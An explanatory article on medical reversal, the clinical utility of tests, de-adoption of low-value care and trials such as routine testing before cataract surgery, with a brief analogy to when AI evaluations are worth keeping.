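# Medical reversal, the slow abandonment of tests that do not help patients, and how AI evaluations could be retired

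## What medical reversal, clinical utility and de-adoption mean

Medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial shows that an established medical practice is no better than doing less or doing what came before. A randomised trial assigns patients to different courses of care by chance, so any later difference in their health should come from the care rather than from differences between the patients. The practice might be a drug, an operation, a device or a test. It counts as reversed only if doctors had already adopted it, so a new drug that fails its first trial is not a medical reversal.

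Compression stockings for stroke patients are a clear example of medical reversal. National guidelines recommended the stockings to prevent clots in patients' legs, although there was little trial evidence from people who had just had a stroke. In 2009 a trial of about 2,500 such patients compared routine care plus thigh-length stockings with routine care alone. Clots formed in 10% of the patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without, and adverse events were more common with stockings (5% against 1%). *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) lists the stockings as one of 396 reversals.

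"No better" is a statistical judgement that covers results of different strength. The same list includes regular mammograms for women in their forties, because of a trial with 160,921 women. After almost 11 years, the women assigned to yearly mammograms had died of breast cancer 17% less often than the others, but the margin of error ran from 34% less often to 4% more often. The trial did not show a benefit, which is weaker than showing that there is none, so a practice can be in this category without having been proven useless.

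The argument for including such results is that a practice costs money and may do harm, so it seems fair to ask for evidence that it helps. But after two trials failed to support the common hospital practice of wearing gowns and gloves around patients who carry drug-resistant bacteria, some commentators argued that likely harm should weigh more in the decision than clear evidence of benefit. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014) reject that standard in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* because it inflates costs and may draw attention away from more promising measures.

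Practices also fall out of use through replacement, in which a practice that works gives way to one that works better. Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015), in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, give the example of tenecteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks that replaced an older one, alteplase. Patients given alteplase had still received a useful drug, whereas after a reversal the earlier patients turn out to have gained nothing, and some may have been harmed.

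Reversed practices are one kind of low-value care, which means tests or treatments with no benefit, or too little to justify their harm or cost. A test can be low-value even if no trial has examined it, and a useful test becomes low-value care when doctors order it for the wrong patients. *De-adoption and its 43 related terms* (Gnjidic and Elshaug, 2015) reproduces a top-ten list from Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies name care that doctors and patients should question. The list includes imaging for low back pain and testing before low-risk surgery. Many other practices are unproven. Prasad and Ioannidis cite a survey of the Cochrane Database, a large collection of systematic reviews, that found too little evidence to support or refute 49% of the interventions.

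### Why an accurate test can be useless

Doctors usually judge a test by its diagnostic accuracy, which is how well its result matches the patient's true condition. The two measures of accuracy are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. Clinical utility, by contrast, is whether using the test leads to better outcomes for patients than not using it. Narrow definitions count only better health through treatment. Broader ones, as *Value of a Genetic Diagnosis* notes, include "any outcomes important to individuals and families", so a diagnosis may be worth having even when no treatment exists.

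*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter from the US National Academies, gives an example of a fairly accurate test that barely helps doctors decide whom to treat. An exercise electrocardiogram is abnormal in about 70% of people with coronary artery disease and about 15% of people without it. Among 1,000 men with typical angina, a chest pain closely tied to exertion, 900 would have the disease. The test would be abnormal in 630 of those 900 and in 15 of the other 100. A man with an abnormal result therefore has a 98% chance of disease (630 in 645), and a man with a normal result still has a 76% chance (270 in 355). Most physicians would start treatment well below 76%, so they would treat both men. The test is much more useful for a man whose chance of disease was 30% beforehand. An abnormal result raises his chance to 67% and a normal one lowers it to 13%, so the result may well determine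 whether a doctor treats him.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test only between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

The general form of the rule comes from decision theory. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the patient, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The value of a test is the expected utility of the best action chosen after each result, averaged over the results, minus the expected utility of the best action without the test:

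V = Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ E[U(a) | r] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here r is a possible result, P(r) is its probability, a is an action open to the doctor, and E[U(a) | r] is the expected utility of that action once the doctor knows the result. The idea predates its use in medicine. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace an early version to 1884, when Peirce calculated the average profit from predicting tornadoes. They subtract the test's own cost and harm in a separate step.

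Suppose a patient awaiting surgery has a 3% risk of a serious complication, and surgeons postpone only when the risk is above 10%. This threshold follows if operating now has a utility of 10 points, postponing has a utility of 0, and a complication subtracts 100 points. Operating then scores 10 − 100 × risk, which equals the score for postponing when the risk is 10%. Without any test, operating on this patient scores 10 − 100 × 0.03 = 7.

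Now the surgeon can order a test that comes back abnormal for one patient in five. An abnormal result raises the risk to 5% and a normal one lowers it to 2.5%. (The average has to stay at 3%.) Operating scores 5 after an abnormal result and 7.5 after a normal one, so the surgeon operates either way, and the average score is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 7. The value of the test is therefore 7 − 7 = 0, even before subtracting anything for the needle, the bill or the delay. An abnormal result is informative, since it raises the estimated risk by two thirds, but it has no value here because it wouldn't change any surgeon's decision.

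Suppose instead that a test picked out one patient in ten with a 12% risk and left the rest at 2%. The surgeon would postpone surgery for the high-risk patient, which scores 0, whereas operating would score −2. The average would rise from 7 to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, so the test would be worth doing if its own cost and harm came to less than 0.2 points per patient.

In *DECIDE-Lab*, Allenbrand (2026), who works for the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, proves that a test's value before cost is exactly zero if the same action is best after every possible result. Allenbrand also proves that better sensitivity or specificity adds no value as long as the best action is still the same after every result.

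The same question applies to evaluations of AI models, because developers, customers and regulators use them to make decisions such as whether to release, buy or restrict a model. If they would make the same decision whatever the score, the evaluation has no value for that decision, however precisely it measures the model.

A test also has to change decisions in a way that helps the patient. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, describe a trial that compared repeated ultrasound with a combination of ultrasound and a blood test called D-dimer for finding clots in the deep veins of the leg. The combination found 4% more clots, but at follow-up the two groups had fared similarly on every important outcome. The extra clots were probably small ones in the calf that did not matter.

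The clot trial also points to a weakness in the formula, which assumes that the doctor picks the truly best action after each result. Under that assumption, a test's value before cost can never be negative. But real doctors can overreact, and if they prescribe blood thinners for harmless clots, even a free and painless test can leave patients worse off. *New diagnostic tests* points out that false alarms and unclear findings can also worry patients and lead to more testing. The further tests, visits and treatments that follow an unexpected result are called a care cascade.

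Tests can also help patients in other ways. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks (2015), in *Test-treatment RCTs are sheep in wolves' clothing*, point to the direct effects of the procedure, the timing of care, and what patients and clinicians come to believe. In a trial they cite, injured patients who had a bedside ultrasound reached surgery in 57 minutes on average, against 166 minutes for the others, and had fewer serious complications. The formula can include the benefit of faster surgery if "operate now" and "operate in two hours" count as different actions, but a study that measured only the test's accuracy would not show this benefit.

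### How tests enter practice untried

Researchers usually study a new test by giving every patient both the new test and the best existing one, known as the reference standard, and counting how often the two agree. Such a study cannot show whether testing helps patients, because it has no untested patients for comparison. To find that out, researchers have to assign some patients to go without testing, as they did in a well-known trial of routine tests before cataract surgery.

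Regulators seldom ask for such a trial. Rodger and colleagues contrast tests with drugs, which are normally approved on the basis of randomised trials. According to *Rational development and application of biomarkers in the field of autoimmunity*, the maker of a new laboratory test essentially has to show that the measurement is sensitive and precise in a limited number of samples. *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require proof of clinical utility before it clears or approves a test, although payers increasingly want such proof before they cover one.

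American laboratories have had even more freedom with tests they develop and use in-house. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that, as MedTech Dive explains, would have brought these tests under the same framework as medical devices. A federal court struck the rule down in March 2025, and FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* restored the earlier wording that September. The rule would probably not have closed the gap in evidence of clinical utility anyway, because the agency asks little about utility when it approves other tests.

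Trials of tests are also hard to run, because a better test changes the treatment of so few people. In an example from Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks, 20% of patients have a disease and the new test catches an extra 20% of those. Treatment then changes for 4% of all patients, so researchers must enrol 25 people for each one whose care differs. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks often prefer to build a model that links separate evidence on accuracy, timing and treatment. Rodger and colleagues disagree, because tests are so common and costly that they think it imprudent to rely on weaker designs. Their argument seems stronger for a test already in wide use. Patients are easy to find, and the health system may be spending far more on the test than a trial would cost, which is one of Prasad and Ioannidis's criteria for choosing what to test first.

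### De-adoption and de-implementation

De-adoption is a fall in the use of a practice that clinicians had adopted, whatever the cause. De-implementation is a deliberate effort to bring about that fall. If doctors read a trial and stop ordering a test on their own, they have de-adopted it without any de-implementation. A hospital that takes the test off its standard order form is attempting de-implementation, and the attempt may fail.

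Writers in the field also use other terms. Niven and colleagues reviewed 109 publications from a search covering 1990 to early 2014 and counted 43 terms for the process. The most common was "disinvest", which appeared in 39% of the publications, while "de-implement" appeared in 4% and "de-adopt" in 3%. Gnjidic and Elshaug explain that "disinvestment" came from industry, where it meant taking resources away from obsolete items such as machinery. In health care it usually means withdrawing some or all of the money or other resources from care that yields little health for its cost. One form is delisting, a payer's decision to stop paying for a test, either altogether or for certain patients.

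Niven and colleagues use de-adoption and de-implementation almost interchangeably, but they separate studies with an active intervention from studies without one. Use of the practice fell in all 13 studies with an intervention and in 23 of the 26 without one. These figures are a poor guide to what happens with tests. In nine of the 13, the intervention was the withdrawal of a drug from the market, which leaves doctors little choice. The only practice in the 39 studies that was not a treatment was the pulmonary artery catheter, a tube that doctors thread into the artery leading to the lungs to take measurements in critically ill patients.

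Niven and colleagues divide de-adoption into four phases. Many of the 109 publications deal with more than one phase, so the counts for each phase add up to more than 109.

| Phase | What it involves | Publications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify | Finding out which practices are of low value | 51 |
| Facilitate | Reducing their use | 44 |
| Evaluate | Measuring what the effort achieved | 54 |
| Sustain | Preventing a return to the old practice | 2 |

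For the evaluation phase, more than half of the 39 studies used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in use after an event with the trend projected from earlier data. This method can show a fall in use, but only for as long as researchers keep collecting data. Hardly anyone had studied what happens later. Niven and colleagues think clinicians will very likely drift back to the practice they are used to, sometimes without noticing, unless there is a plan to prevent it.

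## Counts of overturned practices in medical journals

Researchers have mostly used journals to estimate how many medical practices are of low value. Some check whether later studies agreed with published claims that a treatment works. Others collect trials of practices that doctors already use and count how many of the practices failed. The two methods give very different percentages, which people often quote as if they measured the same thing. Niven and colleagues, for example, put the prevalence of low-value practices at 16% to 46%, but neither figure is a share of the practices in use. The lower one matches a count of famous claims that later research contradicted, and the upper one matches a count of trials that one journal published in one year.

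### Claims that later studies contradicted

*Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) started with 115 articles, each cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 49 reported original research on whether a treatment or preventive measure works, and 45 of the 49 concluded that it did. Ioannidis then searched for other studies of the same questions that were similar in size, larger, or better controlled. For 7 of the 45 claims (16%), the later research found no benefit. For another 7, it found a weaker effect, which usually meant that the reduction in risk was at most half the original one, or that the benefit was brief or limited to fewer patients. Later studies supported 20 claims, and nobody had properly retested the other 11. Excluding those 11, later research contradicted 21% of the claims and contradicted or weakened 41%.

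One of the contradicted claims concerned hormone therapy after menopause. The Nurses' Health Study followed 48,470 women who chose for themselves whether to take hormones, and found 44% less coronary artery disease among those who did. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to hormones or placebo and found 29% more coronary events in the hormone group. Later research contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 claims from studies without random assignment, compared with 9 of the 39 from randomised trials. The randomised trials whose claims were contradicted or weakened were smaller, with a median of 624 patients against 2,165 for the rest.

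High citation counts do not seem to explain the result. Ioannidis also checked 49 less-cited articles from the same journals and years. Later studies had contradicted 2 of them and found smaller effects than 8 others had reported.

Niven, who works in critical care, has since studied what happens when clinical studies are repeated. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* (Li, Javidan and colleagues, including Niven, 2026) reports recent estimates that more than half of repeated studies disagree with the original. Disagreement is a looser standard than contradiction, because a repeat that fails to give an identical or nearly identical result does not necessarily show that the practice is useless.

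*Medical reversals in primary health care* (Ruchon, 2019) found a much lower figure in family medicine. It took 408 randomised trials from a database of short summaries for family doctors, written between 2002 and 2007. Pairs of physicians compared each trial's conclusion with clinical reference works as they stood in 2019, and judged that 34 conclusions (8.3%) had been reversed. The database's editors had picked the trials for their relevance to patients, which may have favoured more reliable research. But many of the trials were presumably never repeated, so their conclusions had not been tested again and could not have been overturned.

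### Trials of practices already in use

Prasad, Gall and Cifu used the second method when they introduced the term "medical reversal" in 2011. They counted articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 2009. *Evidence Reversal* (Qureshi, 2017) reports that 46% of the trials that tested an established practice contradicted it.

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) extended the count to all 2,044 original articles in the same journal from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 dealt with a medical practice, of which 981 tested a new practice and 363 tested one already in use. Of the 363, 146 (40%) found the existing practice no better than a lesser one, 138 (38%) supported it, and 79 were inconclusive.

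Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017 to avoid repeating the earlier work. They found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices and set aside 1,373 because the practice was new. Of the other 1,644 trials, 1,229 supported the established practice or were inconclusive, which left 415 possible reversals. The team then looked for a systematic review of each one, which gathers all the trials on a question, and removed 19 because a review contradicted the trial, leaving 396 reversals.

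There have been few counts since. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals*, applied similar methods to three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and found 64 reversals. The practices had been in use for a median of 9 years, and a maximum of 50, before the trials that reversed them. These durations are minimums, because the team dated each practice from the published proof of use it found.

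Qureshi's count covered the *New England Journal* from 2000 to 2016, so it overlaps with the 2013 review and can be used to check it. Qureshi included 611 randomised trials of established practices and classed 331 of them as reversals.

The same reversals look common or rare depending on what they are divided by:

| Count | Reversals | Share of all articles | Share of articles or trials about a medical practice | Share of those that tested an established practice |
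| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 7% | 11% | 40% |
| Qureshi | 331 | 9% | 19% | 54% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 6% | 13% | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 64 | 1% | 4% | 13% |

Herrera-Perez and colleagues report in their summary of results that 13% of the trials were reversals. A trial of a new drug cannot reverse an established practice, so this figure partly reflects how much space journals give to new treatments. Dividing the number of reversals by the 1,644 trials that could have produced one gives 24%, which is how often an established practice failed when researchers tested it.

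That is still far below the 40% in the 2013 review. The gap comes from how many studies each team classed as tests of an established practice. Reversals made up a similar share of everything the two teams reviewed (11% and 13%), but Prasad and colleagues put 27% of their articles in the "established" category, while Herrera-Perez and colleagues put 54% of their trials there. The later team counted a practice as established if it appeared in guidelines or if they could show it was in use outside research, even if few doctors had taken it up. It is hard to know how much of the gap this rule explains, since the journals and years also differ and the 2013 review was not limited to randomised trials.

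The difference between Qureshi's 54% and the earlier 40% is easier to explain. Qureshi sorted every trial into one of two classes, with no "inconclusive" category. Dropping the 79 inconclusive articles from the 2013 review raises its figure to 51%. Qureshi's definition was also wider, because it included 52 cases, out of 331, in which doctors had thought a practice harmful, ineffective or inferior and the trial showed that it helped. Those are not medical reversals in the usual sense, and without them Qureshi's share would be 46%.

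None of these percentages applies to medicine as a whole. The 363 articles in the 2013 review were not a random sample of what doctors do, because researchers tend to run trials of practices that somebody doubts. Hardly anyone would run a trial on whether to set broken bones, for example. The review's 40% is the failure rate among practices that researchers chose to test and whose results a leading journal's editors chose to publish. Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013), however, reported the review as showing that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective.

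### Why so few of the reversals are tests

Only 15 of the 396 reversals concerned tests. Nine were screening tests, which look for disease in people without symptoms, and six were diagnostic instruments. In the cancer journals, one of the 64 reversals was a screening test. Ioannidis's count excluded diagnostic tests because it was limited to treatments and preventive measures.

The true number may be a little higher than 15, because measuring devices could have been listed as devices or procedures. HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common* quotes a passage in which Prasad mentions diagnostic tests, screening tests and "monitoring, and treatment-guiding devices" among the 146 earlier reversals. Even so, drugs alone account for 129 of the 396.

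So either most tests in use are sound or few of them have faced a trial. Counting all the trials of established tests, including those that the tests passed, would show which is true. But Herrera-Perez and colleagues sort only the reversals by type, so their figures don't give a failure rate for tests. If tests failed as often as other established practices (24% of the time), 15 reversals would imply roughly 62 trials of tests among the 1,644. If tests failed half as often, the number would be roughly 125. Either figure is small for 15 years of publishing, given how many different tests doctors order.

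Trials of tests are probably rare because regulators seldom ask for them and they need so many patients. A company whose test is already selling also has little to gain from a trial that might show it to be useless. Industry alone paid for 9% of the trials behind the 396 reversals, while sources outside industry paid for 64%. By comparison, industry funded between 35% and 49% of the trials registered in the main American database from 2006 to 2014.

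Other ways of looking for low-value care find tests quite often. Of the 109 publications on de-adoption that Niven and colleagues reviewed, 27 dealt with diagnostic practices and 68 with treatments. Tests were therefore outnumbered by about 2.5 to 1, compared with about 25 to 1 in the list of 396. The list most likely includes few tests because researchers have seldom run trials of them, so the low number should not be taken as evidence that the tests in use are good.

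### Objections to the counts

Journals choose which trials to print, which could push the counts up or down. Trials that overturn a common practice are newsworthy, so the leading journals may print more than their share of reversals. But many negative trials go unreported, 60% by one estimate that Haslam and colleagues cite. Their own list lacks olaratumab, a drug for cancers called sarcomas. Its manufacturer took it off the market after it failed a large trial, but the result had not yet come out as a full journal article.

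In comments published by *eLife*, reviewers of the 2019 paper asked why the team had left out the *BMJ*, which had a strong record of printing such work. Herrera-Perez and colleagues replied that their funding covered three journals, and that reading those had taken 7,000 hours. Journals' selection of what to print is a serious problem for estimating the percentage of practices that are overturned. It affects the list itself much less, because the evidence against each practice comes from its own trial and doesn't depend on what else the journal printed.

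Coding also requires judgement. When Qureshi and a colleague separately decided which practices counted as established, their initial agreement was 69% on a scale called kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect. Ioannidis and a second rater reached 92%, but they only had to judge whether later studies supported a claim. Herrera-Perez and colleagues had two people code every trial, a third settle disagreements and four physicians check the final list. This makes the coding more consistent but doesn't determine how the categories should be defined.

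The *eLife* reviewers suspected that the definition of a reversal was too permissive. The team called this "a fair point" and acknowledged that use of a listed practice might range from slight to nearly universal. For example, the list includes wearable activity trackers for losing weight. In the trial, people on a weight-loss programme lost 3.5 kg over two years with the device and 5.9 kg without it, but it's doubtful that wearing a tracker was ever an established medical practice the way compression stockings were. A coding rule also widens the category. When a trial compared two established treatments, the more expensive one counted as a reversal unless it did better than the cheaper one.

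More worryingly, some of the trials may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Nicotine patches for pregnant smokers are on the list because of a trial of 1,050 women, in which 9.4% of those given real patches stopped smoking, compared with 7.6% of those given dummy patches. The odds of quitting were 26% higher with the real patches, but the margin of error ran from 18% lower to 96% higher. A later Cochrane review estimated that nicotine replacement raises the rate of quitting in late pregnancy by about 40%, which is well inside that margin. The review also noted that nicotine replacement may be no better than placebo once trials without a placebo are excluded. It is still unclear whether the patches work, so it seems premature to call the trial a reversal.

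Qureshi checked the 611 trials for signs of this problem and found that 42% had enrolled fewer patients than planned or had not reported a target. The odds of a reversal were 1.04 times as high in trials with enough patients as in the others, with a margin of error from 0.74 to 1.46. Trials with a lower risk of bias produced more reversals than weaker ones, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for other features of the trials. These results count against the idea that reversals are mostly a product of poor research, but the margin of error is wide enough that trial size could still have a moderate effect.

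### How many reversals could be wrong

The likely number of false reversals depends on the power of the trials, which is the chance that a trial detects a benefit of the size it was designed to find, if that benefit exists. Suppose researchers test 1,000 established practices, 600 of which work. With 80% power, the trials detect a benefit in 480 of the 600 and miss it in 120. If 5% of trials of useless practices wrongly show a benefit, 20 of the 400 useless practices look effective and the other 380 give a null result, meaning no detectable benefit. Of the 500 null results in total, 120 (24%) are wrong.

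At 50% power the trials miss 300 of the 600 practices that work. There are now 680 null results, and 300 of them (44%) are wrong. The general formula is

F = w(1 − p) / [w(1 − p) + (1 − w)(1 − a)]

where F is the share of null results that are wrong, w is the share of tested practices that work, p is the power and a is the false-positive rate.

Nobody knows the true value of w. The assumption of 60% fits the 2013 review fairly well, because at 80% power it implies that half of all trials give a null result, and the review's figure was 51% after excluding inconclusive articles. If only 30% of the tested practices worked, 8% of the null results would be wrong at the same power. So a reversal is more believable when there was little reason to expect the practice to work.

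The calculation casts more doubt on the 2019 list. With 80% power, a fifth of trials would give a null result even if every practice worked, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues found reversals in only 24% of the trials of established practices. On those numbers alone, most of the 396 reversals could be mistakes.

The systematic reviews make that unlikely. They confirmed 209 of the reversals and contradicted the 19 that the team removed, so when a review reached a clear conclusion, it agreed with the trial 92% of the time. The reviews are not an independent check, because a confirming review was supposed to include the trial in question. The team also did not assess the reviews' quality. Nearly half of the list has no confirmation beyond the original trial, because the reviews were inconclusive for 109 of the 396 reversals (28%) and the team found no review for another 78.

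Repeating a trial greatly reduces the risk of error. In the example with 80% power, if researchers repeated all 500 null trials independently, 24 of the 120 practices that work would fail again, along with 361 of the 380 useless ones. Only 6% of the practices that failed twice would be effective. At 50% power the figure would be 29%, so a second null result from a small trial is much weaker evidence that a practice doesn't work than one from a large trial.

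Repeating a trial does not help if only a few patients benefit and every trial reports only the average result. Haslam and colleagues give the example of erlotinib and gefitinib, two drugs for advanced lung cancer. Several trials found no gain in survival, but later research showed that the drugs worked in patients whose tumours had particular changes in the EGFR gene. The trial results were correct for the average patient, but a health system that had dropped the drugs altogether would have denied them to the patients they helped.

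In at least one case, regulators and doctors turned against a practice and the evidence then changed again. Surgeons treat narrowed leg arteries with devices that release a drug to keep the artery open. Li and colleagues recount that a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials, suggested that patients treated with these devices were more likely to die. The FDA issued a warning, and clinicians in many countries sharply cut their use. That analysis had combined each trial's published totals. A later one used individual patients' records and found no effect on deaths, and the FDA removed its warning. By then the scare had stopped or slowed some trials in the field, and patients had gone without devices that had kept arteries open for longer in many earlier trials.

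## Randomised trials that found testing made no difference

In a trial of a test, researchers randomly choose which patients are tested, let doctors treat everyone, and later compare the health of the two groups. They don't need to know whether any particular result was correct, and even a perfectly accurate test fails if the tested patients end up no healthier than the others.

The untested group seldom goes without any tests, because doctors can usually order one when a patient's symptoms or history call for it. Many of these trials therefore compare routine testing with testing for a specific reason. If the two groups do equally well, that is evidence against routine testing, but the test may still be useful for patients with a reason to have it.

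El Dib, Tikkinen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Systematic survey of randomized trials evaluating the impact of alternative diagnostic strategies* that an accurate test can fail to help patients in several ways. The result may add nothing to what the doctor already knows, leave the treatment unchanged, or change the treatment without making the patient any better.

*Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* describes the standard version of the design, in which researchers also fix in advance what doctors must do after each result. Only 17 of the 103 trials that El Dib and colleagues surveyed did this for both groups. Most of the others let doctors use the results as they saw fit. That is closer to ordinary practice, but a disappointing outcome could then come from how doctors responded rather than from the test itself.

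### Routine tests before cataract surgery

Surgeons usually remove cataracts under local anaesthetic and send the patient home the same day. Most patients are old, so their blood tests and heart tracings are often abnormal. AHRQ's *Routine Preoperative Testing Before Cataract Surgery* estimates that in the 1990s routine testing before these operations cost Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, about $150 million a year.

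In *The value of routine preoperative medical testing before cataract surgery*, Schein, Katz and colleagues (2000) randomised 19,557 operations on 18,189 patients at nine centres. Every patient gave a medical history and had a physical examination. Before half the operations, patients also had a standard set of tests: an electrocardiogram, a blood count, and measurements of salts, glucose and two markers of kidney function. Patients took their own doctor a letter explaining whether to order the tests, according to MDedge's *Routine medical testing before cataract surgery*. The trial excluded anyone who was due to have a general anaesthetic or had suffered a heart attack in the previous three months.

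Both groups had 31.3 adverse medical events per 1,000 operations, counting the day of surgery and the week after it. The most common were treatment for high blood pressure and for abnormal heart rhythms. Events during surgery were slightly more frequent with testing (19.7 per 1,000 against 19.2), and later events were slightly less frequent (12.1 against 12.6).

Cochrane's *Routine preoperative medical testing for cataract surgery* (2019) added smaller trials from Brazil and Italy, for a total of 21,531 operations. There were 353 adverse events with routine testing and 354 without. The odds ratio (the odds of an event with testing divided by the odds without it) was 1.00. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.86 to 1.16. If the true ratio were 0.86, testing would prevent four or five events per 1,000 operations.

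The tests seem not to have helped patients because they did not change decisions about care. Surgeons cancelled about as many operations with the tests as without them (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.78 to 1.21). The trials did not record smaller changes in care, such as a different drug during the operation. But *Barriers to reducing preoperative testing for low-risk surgical procedures* cites another review, of cataract surgery and other outpatient procedures, which concluded that routine tests did not affect clinical management. The *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* cites a cohort of 440,857 cataract patients, more than half of whom still had a preoperative test.

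### Early imaging for back pain

Doctors often order an X-ray or scan for back pain even when nothing suggests a serious cause such as cancer or infection. *Imaging strategies for low-back pain* (Chou, Fu and colleagues, 2009) combined six trials, with 1,804 such patients in total, that compared immediate imaging with usual care. Because the trials used different scales for pain and function, the review expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients' scores vary. By convention, a difference must be at least 0.2 to count as small.

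| Outcome | Follow-up | Difference with immediate imaging | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pain | Up to 3 months | 0.19 worse | 0.01 better to 0.39 worse |
| Pain | 6 to 12 months | 0.04 better | 0.15 better to 0.07 worse |
| Function | Up to 3 months | 0.11 worse | 0.29 better to 0.50 worse |
| Function | 6 to 12 months | 0.01 worse | 0.17 better to 0.19 worse |

After 6 to 12 months, even the favourable end of each interval falls short of a small benefit. The data on function in the first three months are too limited to rule one out.

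Four of the six trials tested X-rays and two tested MRI or CT scans. *Is Immediate Imaging Important in Managing Low Back Pain?* (Andersen, 2011) describes one of the scanning trials, which had a particularly informative design. Every patient had an MRI scan within three weeks of the pain starting, and patients were then randomly assigned either to learn the result, along with their doctors, or not, so the two groups differed only in what they knew. After six weeks, the groups were equally satisfied and could do the same everyday activities, but the patients who had not seen their results rated their general health higher.

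Here the scan seems to have failed at the earliest point, by adding nothing useful to what the doctor already knew. Scans often show abnormalities in people without back pain, so an abnormality in someone with back pain may be older than the pain and unrelated to it. In the MRI trial, the researchers found that scans added nothing to the clinical assessment when doctors planned non-surgical treatment.

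A trial that withholds results can also show that a test works. El Dib and colleagues include one in which women whose babies were lying bottom first all had an MRI scan of the pelvis late in pregnancy. Obstetricians learned the measurements for half of them. Of the women whose measurements they knew, 19% (22 of 118) needed an emergency caesarean, compared with 35% (41 of 117) of the others.

The *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* on low back pain is more favourable to imaging than Chou and colleagues are. It draws on three trials with more than four months of follow-up, and reports that patients who had imaging scored better on some scales of pain and mental health, differed little or not at all in function, and had more repeat scans and outpatient visits. In at least one of the X-ray trials, *Radiography of the lumbar spine in primary care patients* (2001), patients knew whether they had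 had an X-ray and rated their own pain, so some of the improvement may come from feeling that a doctor had taken the problem seriously. Any lasting effect on pain is probably tiny, given the narrow confidence interval in the larger analysis.

### Home glucose monitoring

People with diabetes can check their blood sugar at home by pricking a finger. Those who inject insulin use the readings to set the dose. Many people with type 2 diabetes don't take insulin, so it is less clear what they should do with a reading. More than 75% of them still test regularly.

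*Glucose Self-Monitoring in Non–Insulin-Treated Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Young, Buse and colleagues, 2017) randomised 450 such patients from 15 practices in North Carolina to three groups. One group did not test their blood glucose, one tested once a day, and one tested once a day with a meter that sent automatic advice based on each reading. Three quarters of the patients were already testing when they joined, so most of the first group had to stop.

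The main measure was haemoglobin A1c, a percentage that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. After a year, it was 0.05 points lower with plain testing than without testing (interval 0.27 lower to 0.17 higher) and 0.09 points lower with testing and messages (0.31 lower to 0.14 higher). Quality of life did not differ either. The researchers designed the trial to have at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.325 points. For the two testing groups combined, the interval ran from 0.26 lower to 0.12 higher, so a benefit of that size is unlikely.

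The testing groups had a benefit at six months, when their haemoglobin A1c was 0.33 points lower (interval 0.12 to 0.54). These values came from patients' ordinary medical records rather than scheduled measurements, so they are less reliable than the final ones. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the share of patients testing daily fell from about 90% to 55% over the year, which might explain why the benefit disappeared. But the final result was much the same when Young and colleagues left out patients who had not followed their assigned plan. That comparison is weaker than the main one, because people who keep testing for a year probably differ in other ways from those who give up.

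The readings also had little effect on treatment. Doctors received summaries of them with suggested options, but prescriptions changed for only a few more patients in the testing groups than in the group without testing. Testing brought no lasting benefit because neither patients nor doctors did much with the information for long.

Earlier trials had disagreed. Young and colleagues report reductions of about 0.2 points from simple testing and close to 0.5 in studies that taught patients or clinicians to interpret the readings. *Practice network-based care management for patients with type 2 diabetes* cites a Cochrane review of 12 trials, which found only a small effect up to six months in people who had been diabetic for more than a year. In *Self-monitoring of Blood Glucose in Non-Insulin Treated Type 2 Diabetes*, Parsons, Luzio and colleagues (2017) set out a new trial of "structured" monitoring,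 in which patients and clinicians learn how to respond to the readings. Young and colleagues' trial used automatic messages, which are a poor substitute for such training, so it does not rule out a benefit from it.

### Stress tests after a stent

In percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), doctors open a narrowed heart artery with a balloon and usually leave a stent, a small mesh tube, to hold it open. A stress test done afterwards shows how well blood reaches the heart muscle when the heart is working hard, and an abnormal result may mean that an artery has narrowed again.

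The POST-PCI trial, which Park and colleagues published in 2022 as *Routine Functional Testing or Standard Care in High-Risk Patients after PCI*, assigned 849 patients to a routine stress test 12 months after PCI and 857 to standard care. The test was a nuclear scan or an ultrasound of the heart under stress. Patients could have an exercise electrocardiogram instead, but the researchers discouraged it because it gives many false alarms, according to the American College of Cardiology's *POST PCI* (2022).

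Within two years, 46 of the tested patients (5.5%) and 51 of the others (6.0%) died, had a heart attack or were admitted to hospital with unstable chest pain. The rate was 10% lower with testing, but the confidence interval ran from 39% lower to 35% higher, which does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. The test also took place a year into the two-year study, so it could not have prevented earlier events, and counting those makes any effect of testing harder to detect.

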